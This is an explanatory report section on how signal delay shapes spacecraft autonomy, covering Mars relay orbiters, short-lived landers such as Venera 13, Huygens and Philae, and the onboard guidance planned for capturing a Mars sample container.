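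The return to timed sequences is weaker evidence about trust, because a team that trusted the planner but expected no benefit from it would have made the same choice as a team that distrusted it. The January 2026 conjunction was a better test because the planner had run the rover for more than 700 sols by then. If the team kept using the planner through that conjunction, it probably made the 2023 decision because the planner was new.

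### What a relay orbiter does

Outside conjunction, rovers send most of their data through orbiters. When an orbiter comes over the horizon, it contacts the rover by radio, receives and stores the rover's data, and then sends the data to Earth, sometimes hours later. Orbiters can also relay commands from Earth to rovers. Space Daily's *In 2021, Blue Origin challenged NASA’s decision to award SpaceX its first* (2026) explains that a relay lets a rover or lander carry a smaller radio and still return more data than a direct link would usually allow.

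A rover can send data faster through an orbiter because the orbiter is much closer than Earth. A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches an antenna of a given size falls with the square of the distance. If an orbiter is 1,000 kilometers from the rover when Earth is 360 million kilometers away, an antenna on Earth would receive about 130 billion times less power than the same antenna on the orbiter. Ground stations make up much of the difference with huge dishes and very sensitive receivers, but a rover's direct link is still slow. The orbiter can handle the long leg to Earth better than the rover because it has room for a larger dish and does not have to carry it over terrain.

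Suppose a rover can send 1 million bits per second to an orbiter and 10,000 bits per second directly to Earth. An eight-minute orbiter pass would carry 480 million bits. Sending the same data directly would take 13 hours and 20 minutes, and the rover would have to keep its transmitter powered and Earth in view throughout.

Passes are short because relay orbiters usually fly low. An orbiter 300 kilometers above Mars circles the planet in about 113 minutes. Even if it flies directly overhead, it stays above a rover's horizon for less than 15 minutes. If hills or the rover's body block the lowest 10 degrees of sky, that falls to between 9 and 10 minutes. On most orbits, the orbiter doesn't pass close enough to make contact, because Mars's rotation has carried the rover away from its path. This is why Curiosity typically gets only three to five useful passes after its morning commands, even though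 it can use several orbiters.

A higher orbiter would stay in view longer. At about 17,000 kilometers, it would circle Mars once per rotation of the planet, so it could stay above one region and keep continuous contact with a rover there. But at that distance, the rover's signal would be more than 3,000 times weaker than at 300 kilometers. To keep the same data rate, the rover would need a stronger radio or the orbiter would need a larger antenna.

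### How much a relay shortens the loop

In the loop-time formula, T = 2d/c + W + G, extra relay passes reduce W, the wait for contact. They barely change the signal's travel time, 2d/c, because a detour through an orbiter a few thousand kilometers away adds only about a hundredth of a second.

A hypothetical rover finishes a drive at noon, when Mars is 20 light-minutes from Earth, and its team needs five hours to plan a response. With sparse passes, an orbiter collects the rover's data at 16:00 and starts sending them to Earth at 17:00. The data arrive at 17:20 and the team finishes planning at 22:20, but the rover doesn't listen for commands again until 09:00 the next day. With frequent passes, an orbiter collects the data at 13:00 and forwards them immediately. The team finishes at 18:20, and its commands reach an orbiter at 18:40 and the rover at 19:00.

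| Part of the loop | Sparse passes | Frequent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Signal travel, 2d/c | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Wait for contact, W | 15 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Ground's work, G | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Loop time, T | 21 hours | 7 hours |

The extra passes cut the loop by about two-thirds. Continuous contact would cut it only a little further, to 5 hours and 40 minutes. Even if decisions on Earth were instant, the signals would still take 40 minutes to travel. More relays would not have let controllers steer Perseverance during its seven-minute descent.

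A real mission would gain less than the table indicates. To use a seven-hour loop, the team would have to staff its planning room around the clock, and the rover would have to work on a cold Martian evening. A more realistic benefit is that fewer responses would slip to the following sol. A 90-sol mission gets about 90 chances to react to what it finds if results reach the team in time every sol, but only about 45 if they always arrive too late. An extra pass can therefore save a whole sol if it comes soon after a drive and early enough in the team's working day, while one in the middle of the night may not speed up any decision.

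### An aging network

Four orbiters still relay data from the surface, and all also do their own science, according to *Blue Origin wins $700 million contract to build NASA's next Mars orbiter*. Three have been in space for more than 20 years.

| Orbiter | Agency | Launched | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Odyssey | NASA | 2001 | 25 years |
| Mars Express | European Space Agency | 2003 | 23 years |
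| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter | NASA | 2005 | 21 years |
| Trace Gas Orbiter | European Space Agency | 2016 | 10 years |

The fifth relay orbiter was MAVEN, which NASA launched in November 2013 to study the Martian atmosphere. *Mars orbiter MAVEN is lost, NASA confirms* (Bartels, 2026) describes how it also became a vital part of the agency's Mars communications network. On December 6, 2025, MAVEN passed behind Mars, and controllers did not hear from it when expected. They had about three weeks to try to reach it before conjunction began. NASA resumed the attempts in January, once Mars had moved clear of the Sun (NASA, 2026).

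The attempts failed. Williams (2026) reports in *NASA Bids Farewell to MAVEN Mars Mission in Public Teleconference* that a review board NASA convened in February concluded that MAVEN was beyond recovery, and that the agency announced the end of the mission on June 3. According to preliminary findings summarized in Xinhua's *NASA ends decade-long Mars mission after spacecraft loss* (2026), the spacecraft began to spin rapidly after passing behind Mars, which disturbed its orbit and eventually drained its batteries. Without power, its radio could not contact Earth. In June, investigators were still looking for the root cause and expected to publish a final report later in the year.

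Safe mode usually gives operators time to respond, but only while a spacecraft can keep its solar panels in sunlight. MAVEN apparently could not, and its trouble began while Mars was blocking its signal. More contact with Earth would have helped only if operators could have diagnosed the spin and stopped it before the batteries ran down. A better automatic response might have saved the spacecraft, but it is hard to say what that response should have been until investigators establish the cause.

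NASA had already been planning a replacement for its older relays. On September 1, 2026, NASA (2026) announced that it had chosen Blue Origin to build and operate the Mars Telecommunications Network. The fixed-price contract is worth up to about $700 million. Blue Origin must deliver the orbiter by December 31, 2028, and NASA expects it to be working at Mars by 2030. Despite its name, the network will consist of one spacecraft at Mars. Unlike the four existing relays, it will be dedicated to communications, so the needs of the surface missions could determine its orbit. NASA did not specify the orbit in its announcement.

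The orbiter will be a version of Blue Ring, a spacecraft Blue Origin is already producing in Huntsville, Alabama (Jewett, 2026, *Blue Origin Wins Award for NASA’s Mars Telecommunications Network*). The schedule is tight, since NASA only asked for proposals in May 2026. Good opportunities to launch to Mars come about 26 months apart, so a short delay in building the orbiter could greatly delay its arrival. If Odyssey is still working in 2030, it will be 29 years old.

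Rocket Lab, which had also bid, said on September 11 that it had filed a protest against NASA's award to Blue Origin with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal watchdog that reviews such disputes. Congress had limited the competition to eight companies that took part in earlier studies of how to bring Martian samples to Earth, Payload reports, and NASA did not explain why it picked Blue Origin. Rocket Lab argued that the award appeared to break Congress's eligibility rules, according to *Rocket Lab protests NASA's decision to award Blue Origin $700 million Mars* (Wall, 2026). The GAO had not ruled when Space Daily covered the protest on September 12. The law gives it 100 days, which puts the deadline around December 20, 2026.

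### A relay that could see past the Sun

Command pauses at solar conjunction will continue with the new orbiter, because it will circle Mars and its link to Earth will cross the same solar plasma as the links from other Mars spacecraft. Avoiding the plasma would require another relay far from both Earth and Mars.

A relay spacecraft could be placed on Earth's orbit 60 degrees ahead of Earth, where the gravity of the Sun and Earth would help keep it in position. At conjunction, a signal could travel from Mars to the relay and then to Earth. The path from Mars to the relay would come no closer to the Sun than about 90 million kilometers, while a direct signal that passes two degrees from the Sun comes within about 5 million kilometers.

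| Path at conjunction | Distance (million km) | One-way light time |
|---|---|---|
| Mars directly to Earth | 378 | 21 minutes |
| Mars to the relay to Earth | 479 | 27 minutes |

These figures use the planets' average distances from the Sun. The detour would lengthen the signal's travel time by more than a quarter but reduce the wait for contact from two weeks to perhaps a few hours. But a 3-meter relay dish in space has less than a hundredth of the collecting area of a 34-meter dish on Earth, so the data rate from Mars might be about 1 percent of the usual one. That would be enough for commands and health reports but not for the rovers' normal flow of pictures.

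This relay would be hard to justify for robotic missions. A two-week pause every 26 months takes up 1.8 percent of a rover's time, a three-week pause takes up 2.7 percent, and the rover still does some useful work during the pause. By comparison, Perseverance's onboard planner seems to have increased the rover's output by nearly a tenth all year round. Two weeks without contact would do much more harm to a crew on Mars than to a rover, so the relay might be worth its cost once astronauts are there.

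### When to buy contact instead of autonomy

More contact with Earth can replace onboard autonomy only for decisions that can wait while signals travel and the ground team does its work. If a drive ends 35 minutes early and a signal takes 40 minutes to travel both ways, only software on the rover can use the spare time.

Adding relay contact is more useful than adding onboard autonomy when waiting for a pass takes up most of the command cycle and the decision calls for human judgment. Choosing which rock to drill is a good example. Scientists may need hours to discuss it, the rock can wait, and software that made the choice would be hard to test. An extra relay pass at the right time lets the scientists decide a sol sooner. It also returns more of the images and measurements that are the purpose of the mission, which greater autonomy cannot do without a link.

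Several missions can share the cost of a relay orbiter. JPL spent seven years fitting an onboard planner to one rover, whereas a new orbiter could serve every compatible vehicle on or around Mars. But a single orbiter failure can cut contact with all those vehicles at once. A rover that depends on relays still needs a direct-to-Earth link for emergencies and software that can keep it safe through a long loss of contact. Perseverance needed both in October 2026, when radio trouble put it into safe mode while working orbiters were still overhead.

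## Landers that last hours or days: Venus, Titan and comet 67P

A parked Mars rover can wait two weeks without contact, but a lander on Venus has about two hours before heat destroys it, and a battery-powered lander drains its battery while it waits. Despite these time limits, such landers have had very little onboard authority, because their designers made most of the decisions in advance and wrote them into a fixed program.

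The table shows how many times controllers on Earth could react to a result from each lander, calculated as the lander's working life, L, divided by the loop time, T. One column assumes instant replies over an unbroken link, and the other adds six hours of work on Earth to each reply.

| Lander | Working life | One-way light time | Reactions, instant replies | Reactions, six hours' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
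| Venera 13 (Venus, 1982) | 127 minutes on the surface | 2.2 to 14.4 minutes | 4 to 28 | 0 |
| Huygens (Titan, 2005) | 3.7 hours, including descent | 67 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| Philae (comet 67P, 2014) | 56.5 hours from first touchdown | 28.5 minutes | 59 | 8 |
| DAVINCI (Venus, planned for 2033) | About 1 hour of descent | 2.2 to 14.4 minutes | 2 to 13 | 0 |

The Venus rows cover the planet's full range of distances from Earth. Even at the greatest distance, signal delay alone would leave time for a few replies, but there isn't enough time for people to also read the data and prepare commands.

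### Two hours on Venus

The Soviet lander Venera 13 touched down on March 1, 1982, in air at 465 °C and 89.5 times the pressure at Earth's surface, roughly what a submarine would meet 900 meters down. A strong hull can hold back the pressure, but insulation only delays the heat. Once the inside gets too hot, ordinary silicon circuits leak so much current that their transistors no longer switch off properly. A simple model gives the time before that happens:

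t = τ ln[(E − S) / (E − M)]

E is the outside temperature, S is the starting temperature inside, and M is the highest temperature the electronics can tolerate. τ measures how slowly heat gets in, and engineers can raise it by adding better insulation or more material to absorb heat. For a hypothetical lander that starts at −10 °C and fails at 60 °C, the logarithm is 0.16, so lasting two hours takes a τ of about 12.5 hours. Doubling the lander's life means doubling τ. The model leaves out the heat that the electronics give off, which shortens the time further.

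Engineers had planned for Venera 13 to last 32 minutes on Venus. Guinness World Records' *Longest time survived on Venus by a spacecraft* lists its survival time as 127 minutes, compared with 110 for Venera 12 in 1978. Venera 13 may have lasted longer, because the craft relaying its signal was in view for only 127 minutes, according to a chapter from Taylor & Francis.

The Venera landers did not steer. Drew Ex Machina's *Venera 9 and 10 to Venus* describes how those two craft fell for 55 minutes, slowed by a disk-shaped brake, and hit the ground at about 7 meters per second on a shock-absorbing ring. On the surface, a timed program ran the experiments. Venera 13, a later lander, returned eight panoramas, some in color. It extended a drilling arm, picked up soil and analyzed it in a sealed chamber. The program did not use the pictures to choose where to drill, so the arm sampled whatever ground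 it reached.

Color photography and soil analysis both failed on Veneras 11 and 12. Engineers had no time to fix the problems during those missions, but they had almost three years to prepare before Venera 13's launch, and both experiments worked on that lander. This approach works only for a program that can afford to send another lander.

### Huygens and the lost channel

Huygens, the European probe that NASA's Cassini spacecraft carried to Saturn's moon Titan, could receive commands only while attached to Cassini, and the two separated three weeks before the probe arrived. During the descent on January 14, 2005, Cassini was to record the probe's data and forward them to Earth after the probe's mission was over. Controllers therefore could not react even the one time that the table allows.

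Everything Huygens did after separation followed a preset sequence. Timers woke the probe, and the braking force of the atmosphere started the parachute sequence. The probe was due to switch on its two transmitters, Channels A and B, at 09:11 UTC, according to Lakdawalla (2005). It fell for nearly two and a half hours, then transmitted from the surface for another 1.2 hours.

The sequence on Huygens worked, but the one on Cassini contained a mistake. An experiment to measure Titan's winds depended on tiny changes in the frequency of Channel A, so the channel's transmitter on Huygens and its receiver on Cassini each had a very stable oscillator. But nobody had properly programmed the receiver's oscillator into the relay sequence. As *The Huygens Doppler Wind Experiment results from Titan* explains, the receiver never locked onto the signal, and Cassini lost all the Channel A data. According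 to *Astronomy*, the error came from European Space Agency (ESA) instructions that left a switch off.

Even if Cassini had reported the fault at once and Earth had replied instantly, signal delay meant the new command would have arrived 134 minutes later, with about a quarter of an hour of the descent left. Software on Cassini could have acted within a minute, for example by checking the oscillator's power when no signal appeared. But an engineer who had thought of that fault would probably have corrected the command instead of writing software to handle it.

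The loss did less damage than it might have because Channel B worked throughout and radio telescopes in Australia, China, Japan and the United States picked up Channel A's signal directly, which saved the wind measurements. The Space Review describes an earlier flaw in the same radio link. The designers had allowed for one effect of the probe's speed relative to Cassini but lost track of another, and every design review missed the mistake. It would have caused the loss of a substantial amount of data, but engineers found it before arrival and had time to work around it, whereas they discovered the oscillator error only when Huygens was already falling.

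### Philae's landing

ESA's Rosetta spacecraft released Philae, a lander of about 100 kilograms, above comet 67P/Churyumov-Gerasimenko on November 12, 2014. Two preparations had failed during the preceding day. The sequence that conditioned the main battery stopped after a minute, and the tank for a small thruster meant to hold Philae down at touchdown would not open. *104 Hours With Philae* (2014), the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research's account from inside the control center, describes how the team worked around the battery problem and judged that the landing could go ahead without the thruster. The managers gave their approval late that night.

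Philae could not change course after Rosetta released it, either on command or on its own. Rosetta pushed it away at 19 centimeters per second, and a flywheel kept it upright during the seven-hour fall. The accuracy of the landing came from Rosetta's navigation before release, and *Past and Future Comet Missions* (2022) puts the first touchdown only 120 meters from the planned point.

Philae's main onboard decision was whether it had touched down. It carried two accelerometers to detect this, but engineers disabled them after discovering during the cruise that the flywheel's vibrations would trigger them early. The lander relied instead on its landing gear, which pushed back a motor when the feet touched the ground. The resulting signal was supposed to fire two harpoons into the surface and start the thruster.

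Philae correctly detected the touchdown at 15:34 UTC, but its harpoons did not fire. *Partial reconstruction of the rotational motion of Philae spacecraft during its landing* (2016) attributes this to a systematic failure in the anchoring system, which had a backup. A backup does not protect against a fault that both units share. Without anchors or a thruster, Philae bounced in the comet's weak gravity and came to rest at 17:31, about 1.2 kilometers away.

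More onboard autonomy might have improved Philae's first observations, though it would not have stopped the lander from bouncing. The first block of science began on schedule after the touchdown signal, while Philae was still in flight, so its first panorama was useless. Scientists on Earth could tell the lander was still moving from changes in the magnetic field, the temperature and the current from the solar cells, and all three readings were available on board. A rule that delayed the panorama until they settled would have been fairly simple, but someone would have had to consider a two-hour bounce likely enough to plan for.

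### A sequence built around a battery

Philae had a non-rechargeable main battery, a smaller rechargeable one and solar panels. *The Philae Lander* (Moussi, Fronton and colleagues, 2016) describes how planners in Toulouse designed its first science sequence with about 1,350 watt-hours available from the main battery. Nobody could measure the remaining charge, so the planners calculated it from what each instrument used. They estimated that keeping the radio link open throughout the descent would take an extra 66 watt-hours and shorten the science by three hours. This implies an average draw of 22 watts, at which the battery would last about 61 hours.

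The landing date also affected the energy budget. ESA and Philae's managers moved the landing from November 11 to November 12 for public relations, which changed when Rosetta would be in view. With the main battery alone, the sequence would be four hours shorter on the new date.

Safe mode would have been a poor answer to trouble, because the lander would have gone on draining its battery while people thought. According to Moussi, Fronton and colleagues (2015), in *Philae*, the planners could not afford to put pauses into the sequence for analysis or decisions. They wrote four blocks of activities instead:

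| Planned order | Main activities | What the block needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pictures, radio sounding, magnetic and gas measurements | Nothing known about the landing |
| Second | Drill two samples and heat them for analysis | A known position and a secure lander |
| Third | Lower an X-ray spectrometer; hammer a probe into the ground | Clear ground in a known direction |
| Fourth | Drill a last sample | Energy that would probably not be left |

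Philae's planners left room between the first two blocks for extra panoramas and for turning the lander toward the Sun. They also prepared a spare two-hour "safe block", which moved no parts, used little energy and could run at any time. It allowed Philae to keep taking harmless measurements while people worked out what had happened.

### What people changed between contacts

Philae could exchange signals with Earth only when Rosetta was above the lander's horizon. According to ESA's *Philae's first science sequence* (2014), signals took about 28.5 minutes to travel each way. Philae had five contact windows, including the one during the landing. When that first window ended, the team could not yet explain some strange data, and it had four chances left to change the plan, about one every 14 hours.

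| Time (UTC) | Event | How it was decided |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 12, 08:35 | Rosetta releases Philae | People approve; spacecraft follow a sequence |
| Nov. 12, 15:34 | Touchdown signal; first science block begins | Sensor and preset sequence |
| Nov. 12, 17:31 | Philae comes to rest | No decision |
| Nov. 13, morning | New panorama, then the safe block four times | People |
| Nov. 13, evening | Hammering probe and X-ray spectrometer | People |
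| Nov. 14, about 09:00 | Drill, then one sample analysis | People |
| Nov. 14, about 22:30 | Turn toward the Sun; last picture and gas analysis | People |
| Nov. 15, 00:36 | Philae shuts down | Battery empty |

The second panorama succeeded partly by luck, because the team reused the settings from the first one without knowing when the Sun would rise at the new site. According to *Dust Impact Monitor (SESAME-DIM) Measurements at Comet 67P/Churyumov-Gerasimenko* (2015), sunlight reached the solar panels for about 1.5 hours in each 12.4-hour comet day, so a picture taken at a random time had about a 12 percent chance of being taken in daylight. The second panorama was, but a later set of landscape pictures came out dark.

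The safe block then gave the team eight hours, about a seventh of Philae's time on the comet, to study the pictures without wasting the battery. Drilling was next in the original plan, but the managers thought it too dangerous because the lander had no anchors and could tip over if the drill hit hard ground. The planners moved on to the third block instead and cut it to fit the time before the next contact. They removed the landing gear movements, shortened the X-ray measurement and added radio ranging to help find the lander.

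By the morning of November 14, the team had decided to use the drill after all. The lander was no more secure than before, but drilling now put fewer measurements at risk. When the team had postponed drilling, Philae still had more than a day of measurements ahead of it. Now it had about 15 hours left at best, the drill was the only instrument nobody had used, and this contact might be the last. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2014) quoted the lander's technical leader that day: "We are struggling for every bit of energy."

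The battery could support only one sample analysis, so the scientists had to choose between two instruments, COSAC and Ptolemy. They jointly chose COSAC because its experiment was shorter and its commands were already on board, and they reduced the experiment to a single temperature step. The teams that lost out accepted the decision. ESA reported that engineers saw the drill reach 25 centimeters below the lander's base before Rosetta dropped below the horizon.

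Philae carried out every step of the drilling and transfer, but at first nobody knew whether any soil had reached the oven, according to *Philae finds hard ice and organic molecules*. *Rosetta et après* (2018) listed a drilled sample among the things Philae could not obtain. Drilling still seems a reasonable gamble, because waiting would have saved the lander for a few more hours of less valuable work.

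At the last contact before Philae shut down, controllers turned the lander so that its largest solar panel faced the Sun. The panels were producing 3.5 watts, but Philae needed 5.5 to restart. It woke in June 2015, when the comet was closer to the Sun. With about four more months of operation possible, the team became cautious again. In *More haste, less speed*, from the French space agency CNES, Francis Rocard calls whether to try drilling again a very tough decision and asks, "Might we lose everything?" Contact ended for good on July 9, before the team could do its planned science.

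The drill decisions show how a lander's remaining life can change which risks are worth taking. Philae's software could have estimated the remaining charge and followed a rule to drill when the charge fell below some level. A rule for weighing one possible sample of comet soil against hours of safer measurements would have been much harder to write. People could make that choice in time, so they did not need to delegate it to the software.

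Moussi and colleagues emphasize that the team invented little during those two days. Every change deleted or shortened a planned activity, or inserted one that engineers had already tested. One lesson they draw for future missions is that a larger library of ready-made commands would have helped. They also found that having to give the lander its go-ahead during a contact made it harder to get the most science out of it. Software that could start the next tested block on its own would have reduced some of the waiting without choosing any new goals.

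### DAVINCI

NASA's next Venus probe will again follow a preset timeline. DAVINCI will drop a titanium sphere a meter wide through the atmosphere above Alpha Regio, a mountainous region, and the sphere will relay its measurements through the spacecraft that carried it. NASA now aims to launch the mission in December 2030 and release the probe in January 2033, according to *NASA's ambitious 'decade of Venus' exploration may bank on 1 probe*. An older plan had the probe arriving in June 2031.

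In late August and early September 2026, engineers heated a model of the DaVinci probe to 465 °C six times in a Pennsylvania furnace, taking about an hour each time to match the descent. NASA (2026) announced that the model had passed. *Discesa agli inferi per DaVinci* (Guglielmo, 2026) reports that more than a hundred sensors tracked temperatures during the test. It also reports that the mission was still waiting for approval to begin the final phase of construction.

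The probe has almost no decisions to make. It will drift with the atmosphere as it falls, sampling the gas and photographing the ground. *Revealing the Mysteries of Venus* (2022) predicts touchdown after about 59.7 minutes, with a range from 57 to 66.7, so the timeline needs only a few minutes of slack. The design in that paper included an instrument with machine-learning software that could select the most useful data to return, but the instrument was on the carrier spacecraft, which flies past Venus and has more time.

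Scientists are trying to find mistakes before the Venus descent. In June 2026, they hung a prototype of the camera system and other instruments from a helicopter and flew ten simulated descents over the Utah desert (NASA, 2026). They built maps from the pictures and checked them against existing maps of the same ground. They could use the results of each flight to adjust the next, but they will get only one descent on Venus.

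### Electronics that survive the heat

Engineers can also lengthen L. Better insulation raises τ in the heat formula, but L increases only in proportion. Raising M, the temperature the electronics can withstand, has a much larger effect. If the hypothetical lander's circuits worked up to 300 °C instead of 60 °C, it would last about 13 hours with the same insulation. If they worked above 465 °C, heat would no longer limit its life, although corrosion, wear and lack of power still could.

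Materials such as silicon carbide and diamond make this possible because it takes more energy to free their electrons, so circuits built from them leak less current when hot. In one test that NASA describes, researchers put several such devices in a chamber that reproduces the heat, pressure and corrosive gases of Venus. A computer switched on a diamond diode every hour and recorded how it performed. They also tested a seal made from vermiculite, a heat-resistant mineral.

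Circuits of this kind are far simpler than the processors in a modern spacecraft, so a station built from them could not run anything like Perseverance's onboard planner. It might not need one, because a weather station could measure temperature, pressure and wind at fixed times and transmit the readings whenever an orbiter was overhead. If the station lasted 60 days and could also receive commands, controllers who took a day to respond could adjust it about 60 times, whereas Venera 13's controllers had no chance to adjust their lander.

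### When a fixed program is enough

A fixed program suits a mission whose later steps do not depend on the results of earlier ones. Huygens could measure Titan's air at one height regardless of what it had found higher up. Philae's first block also met this condition, so most of it produced useful data during and after the lander's unplanned bounce. Its drilling block did not meet the condition, because it relied on anchors that had failed.

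The program must also work across the range of conditions the lander is likely to meet. Engineers can predict how long a descent through Venus's atmosphere will take to within several minutes. Philae's designers began planning before they had seen the comet up close, and the lander's final site got less than a quarter of the 6.2 hours of daylight they had required.

If Philae had followed its original sequence, it would have tried to drill on November 13, while unanchored and before making most of its important measurements. People on Earth prevented this because Philae operated long enough for them to replan four times. Battery-powered landers on Europa might allow fewer rounds of replanning. People could still write and test the blocks of a sequence in advance, as they did for Philae, but software would have to check whether the lander was secure, lit and charged, and choose which block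 to run.

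## Capturing a sample container in Mars orbit

Plans to bring Martian rocks to Earth call for a small rocket to launch a container of samples from the surface and for an orbiter to find, approach and capture it. Unlike Philae, which could not steer after its release, a spacecraft chasing an object in orbit can stop at a safe distance, wait for instructions from Earth, and back away if something looks wrong.

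No spacecraft has yet captured a sample container in Mars orbit. The most detailed published design is for the Earth Return Orbiter, which Airbus was developing for ESA. It was meant to collect Perseverance's samples under Mars Sample Return, a joint NASA-ESA campaign. The US Congress left the campaign unfunded in January 2026, and ESA's member states later asked the agency to cancel the orbiter. By then, engineers had worked out in detail which decisions controllers on Earth would make and which the orbiter would make.

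### Finding a silent object

The container would be about the size of a basketball and hold up to 30 sample tubes, according to *The NASA/ESA Mars Sample Return Campaign* (Martin-Mur, Sánchez Pérez and colleagues, 2024). It would have no radio or engine. A two-stage rocket was to put it into an orbit averaging 330 to 500 kilometers above Mars, high enough to last at least ten years. The second stage had no guidance, so the container could end up well above or below its intended orbit. *Target Detection and Orbit Determination for Mars Sample Return* (Olikara, Martin-Mur and colleagues, 2024) simulated a demanding case with an average height of 421 kilometers, give or take 91.

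An error in height soon becomes a much larger error in position, because a higher orbit takes longer to complete. For a nearly circular orbit, each lap adds a position error of

Δs = 3πΔa

where Δa is the error in average height. A team that was wrong by 1 kilometer would look about 9 kilometers too far ahead or behind after one two-hour lap, and about 114 kilometers after a day. If it was wrong by 91 kilometers, the container could be on the opposite side of Mars in little more than a day.

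The orbiter would therefore look first for the rocket's spent second stage, which is larger than the container and would send radio beeps for up to nine days. Every 10 minutes, the orbiter's camera would take 20 pictures in quick succession. People on Earth could flick through each set and look for a moving dot. Software could find fainter targets by guessing how the target moves, shifting the pictures to match and adding them together.

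In the simulations, using pictures and beeps together determined the container's orbit accurately enough for the second stage within 5.5 days in 99 percent of cases. Pictures alone took up to 8.3 days, and beeps alone were not accurate enough. The orbiter would then move about 30 kilometers below the container's expected path, where it would overtake the container roughly once a week. The plan allowed 15 days for this second search, enough for two passes.

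Signal delay hardly matters at this stage. One sighting of the container would cut the uncertainty in its height from several kilometers to about 10 meters, and the error in its predicted position would then grow by only about a kilometer a day. Olikara and colleagues found that the container would stay within roughly one camera view for the next two weeks. A team that needed a day to study the pictures and send commands could easily keep up, so the designers kept ground controllers in the loop for the search and orbit matching.

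### Where the orbiter takes over

Onboard guidance begins once the orbiter has matched the container's orbit. *Guidance, Navigation & Control on-board architecture for Mars Sample Return Rendezvous* (Falcoz, Blanc-Paques and colleagues) gives the starting distance as 30 kilometers from the container, while *MSR-ERO RENDEZVOUS NAVIGATION SENSORS AND IMAGE PROCESSING* (Kanani, Marchand and colleagues, 2023) gives it as 40 to 50 kilometers.

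One reason to start closer is that the camera could mistake fewer stars for the container. At 60 kilometers the container is so faint that almost 450 stars in the camera's path could look like it, compared with about 140 at 30 kilometers. Engineers on Earth would send the orbiter the directions of those stars, and its software would ignore the matching pixels. The camera would also compare pairs of images to reject bright specks from protons hitting its detector.

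The orbiter then steers by closed-loop control, as Perseverance did during its landing. The camera measures the container's direction, and a navigation program combines this with earlier measurements and a model of Mars's gravity to estimate the container's position and motion relative to the orbiter. The lighting lets the camera see the container for at most 39 percent of each orbit, so the program relies on its predictions for the rest.

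A camera alone gives no distance, since a container 30 kilometers away and one 60 kilometers away can appear to move in exactly the same way. To tell them apart, the orbiter fires its thrusters by a known amount and measures how far the container's direction shifts:

r ≈ x/θ

Here r is the distance to the container, x is how far the burn has moved the orbiter sideways, and θ is the change in the container's direction, in radians. In a simplified example where the orbiter moves 300 meters, the container is 30 kilometers away if its direction changes by 0.57 degrees, and 60 kilometers away if it changes by 0.29 degrees.

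Kanani and colleagues expected the orbiter to spend about 24 hours at the starting point. In their account, the orbiter's software decides whether the camera's measurements are consistent enough to steer by, whereas Falcoz and colleagues leave that decision to people on Earth. Either approach would work, because a day is long enough for people there to reply.

The distances in the table come from Falcoz and colleagues, except for the search range, which comes from Kanani and colleagues. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses.

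| Stage | Distance to container | Main sensor | Earth's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and orbit matching | Up to 1,500 km | Camera | Studies the pictures and plans the burns |
| Start of onboard guidance | About 30 km | Camera | Approves the camera's measurements |
| Closing in | 30 km to 400 m | Camera | Approves each departure |
| Lining up | 400 m to 60 m | Lidar | Approves the departure |
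| Final approach | 60 m to 1.2 m | Lidar | Makes last checks beforehand; can order a retreat |
| Coasting to capture | Last 1.2 m | None | None |

### Hold points and retreats

As it approaches, the orbiter stops 5 kilometers and then 1 kilometer ahead of the container, then passes to the other side and stops 400 meters behind it. At each hold point, it sends its measurements to Earth and waits for operators to approve the next leg. Operators can also adjust the software for that leg, for example by changing which readings count as a fault. Duteis, a rendezvous engineer for the orbiter, wrote that ESA's operations center is cautious about letting a spacecraft fly itself at Mars.

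The orbiter may have to wait a long time for a go-ahead, so its hold points must be safe even if it loses control of its engines. Each lies on a slightly different orbit from the container's. An orbiter waiting ahead of the container and 10 meters lower travels slightly faster and moves about 94 meters farther ahead on each orbit, so it would drift away from the container if its engines failed.

On the leg from 1 kilometer to 400 meters, by contrast, the orbiter continues unless controllers on Earth order it to stop. It first circles past the container so that they can check the lidar's early readings, then brakes at the 400-meter point on its second pass. The risk is small because controllers have already approved the departure and the path stays outside a safety zone around the container even if a thruster misfires.

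Before any leg on which drifting could end in a collision, the orbiter arms an avoidance maneuver, a burn that pushes it clear. A second computer, with its own sensors and thrusters, monitors the main one and performs the burn if the main computer appears to have failed. The orbiter can therefore retreat without permission, but it generally needs permission to move closer. This division of authority is sensible because a needless retreat uses some fuel and takes a few days, while a collision could destroy the orbiter or lose the samples.

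### The last 60 meters

The orbiter pauses again 60 meters behind the container, or 100 meters in the version Kanani and colleagues describe. Both objects circle Mars at about 3.4 kilometers per second, but the orbiter closes the gap at only 2 to 5 centimeters per second. Covering 60 meters at that speed takes about 20 to 50 minutes.

A signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so operators on Earth might have time to call off the approach. Kanani and colleagues allow them to order a retreat at this stage, but the delay is too long for them to steer the orbiter. It has to arrive within about 10 centimeters of the right line, and a sideways drift of 1 millimeter per second would use up that margin in 100 seconds. The lidar measures the container's position twice a second, and the onboard software corrects the drift before it builds up.

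Once the orbiter is 1.2 meters from the container, it can no longer brake in time to avoid contact. It stops controlling its position and coasts for 24 to 60 seconds, controlling only the direction it faces. The design also switches off automatic fault responses until the orbiter has confirmed the capture, presumably because suddenly switching equipment could spoil the alignment when the orbiter can no longer back away. A NASA-built mechanism then takes in the container, sterilizes its exterior and seals it for the trip home.

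Signal delay makes onboard control necessary only for roughly the last hundred meters. Controllers on Earth could probably plan each burn from 30 kilometers down to a few hundred meters, since the orbiter can wait safely between burns. Onboard guidance over that distance mainly saves time. The container could stay in orbit for years, but the orbiter has to leave Mars while the planets are in the right positions for its return.

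### What has already flown

Several missions have already done parts of this job:

| Mission | One-way light time | Where Earth let go |
|---|---|---|
| Chang'e 5, 2020 | 1.3 seconds | About 50 km from the craft it was to dock with |
| Hayabusa2, 2019 | 19 minutes | About 500 m above the asteroid Ryugu |
| OSIRIS-REx, 2020 | 18.5 minutes | In orbit around the asteroid Bennu, about 4.5 hours before contact |
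| DART, 2022 | 38 seconds | About 90,000 km from its target, 4 hours before impact |

China's Chang'e 5 mission carried out nearly the whole sequence at the Moon. A small ascent craft carried rock samples into lunar orbit. Controllers guided an orbiter to within about 50 kilometers of the craft, and the orbiter's onboard system completed the approach. The orbiter gripped the ascent craft with claws, and the sample container moved across to the orbiter. Chang'e 6 repeated this in June 2024 with samples from the Moon's far side. According to Jones (2022), China chose this complicated method over a direct return to Earth partly to test technology for a Mars mission.

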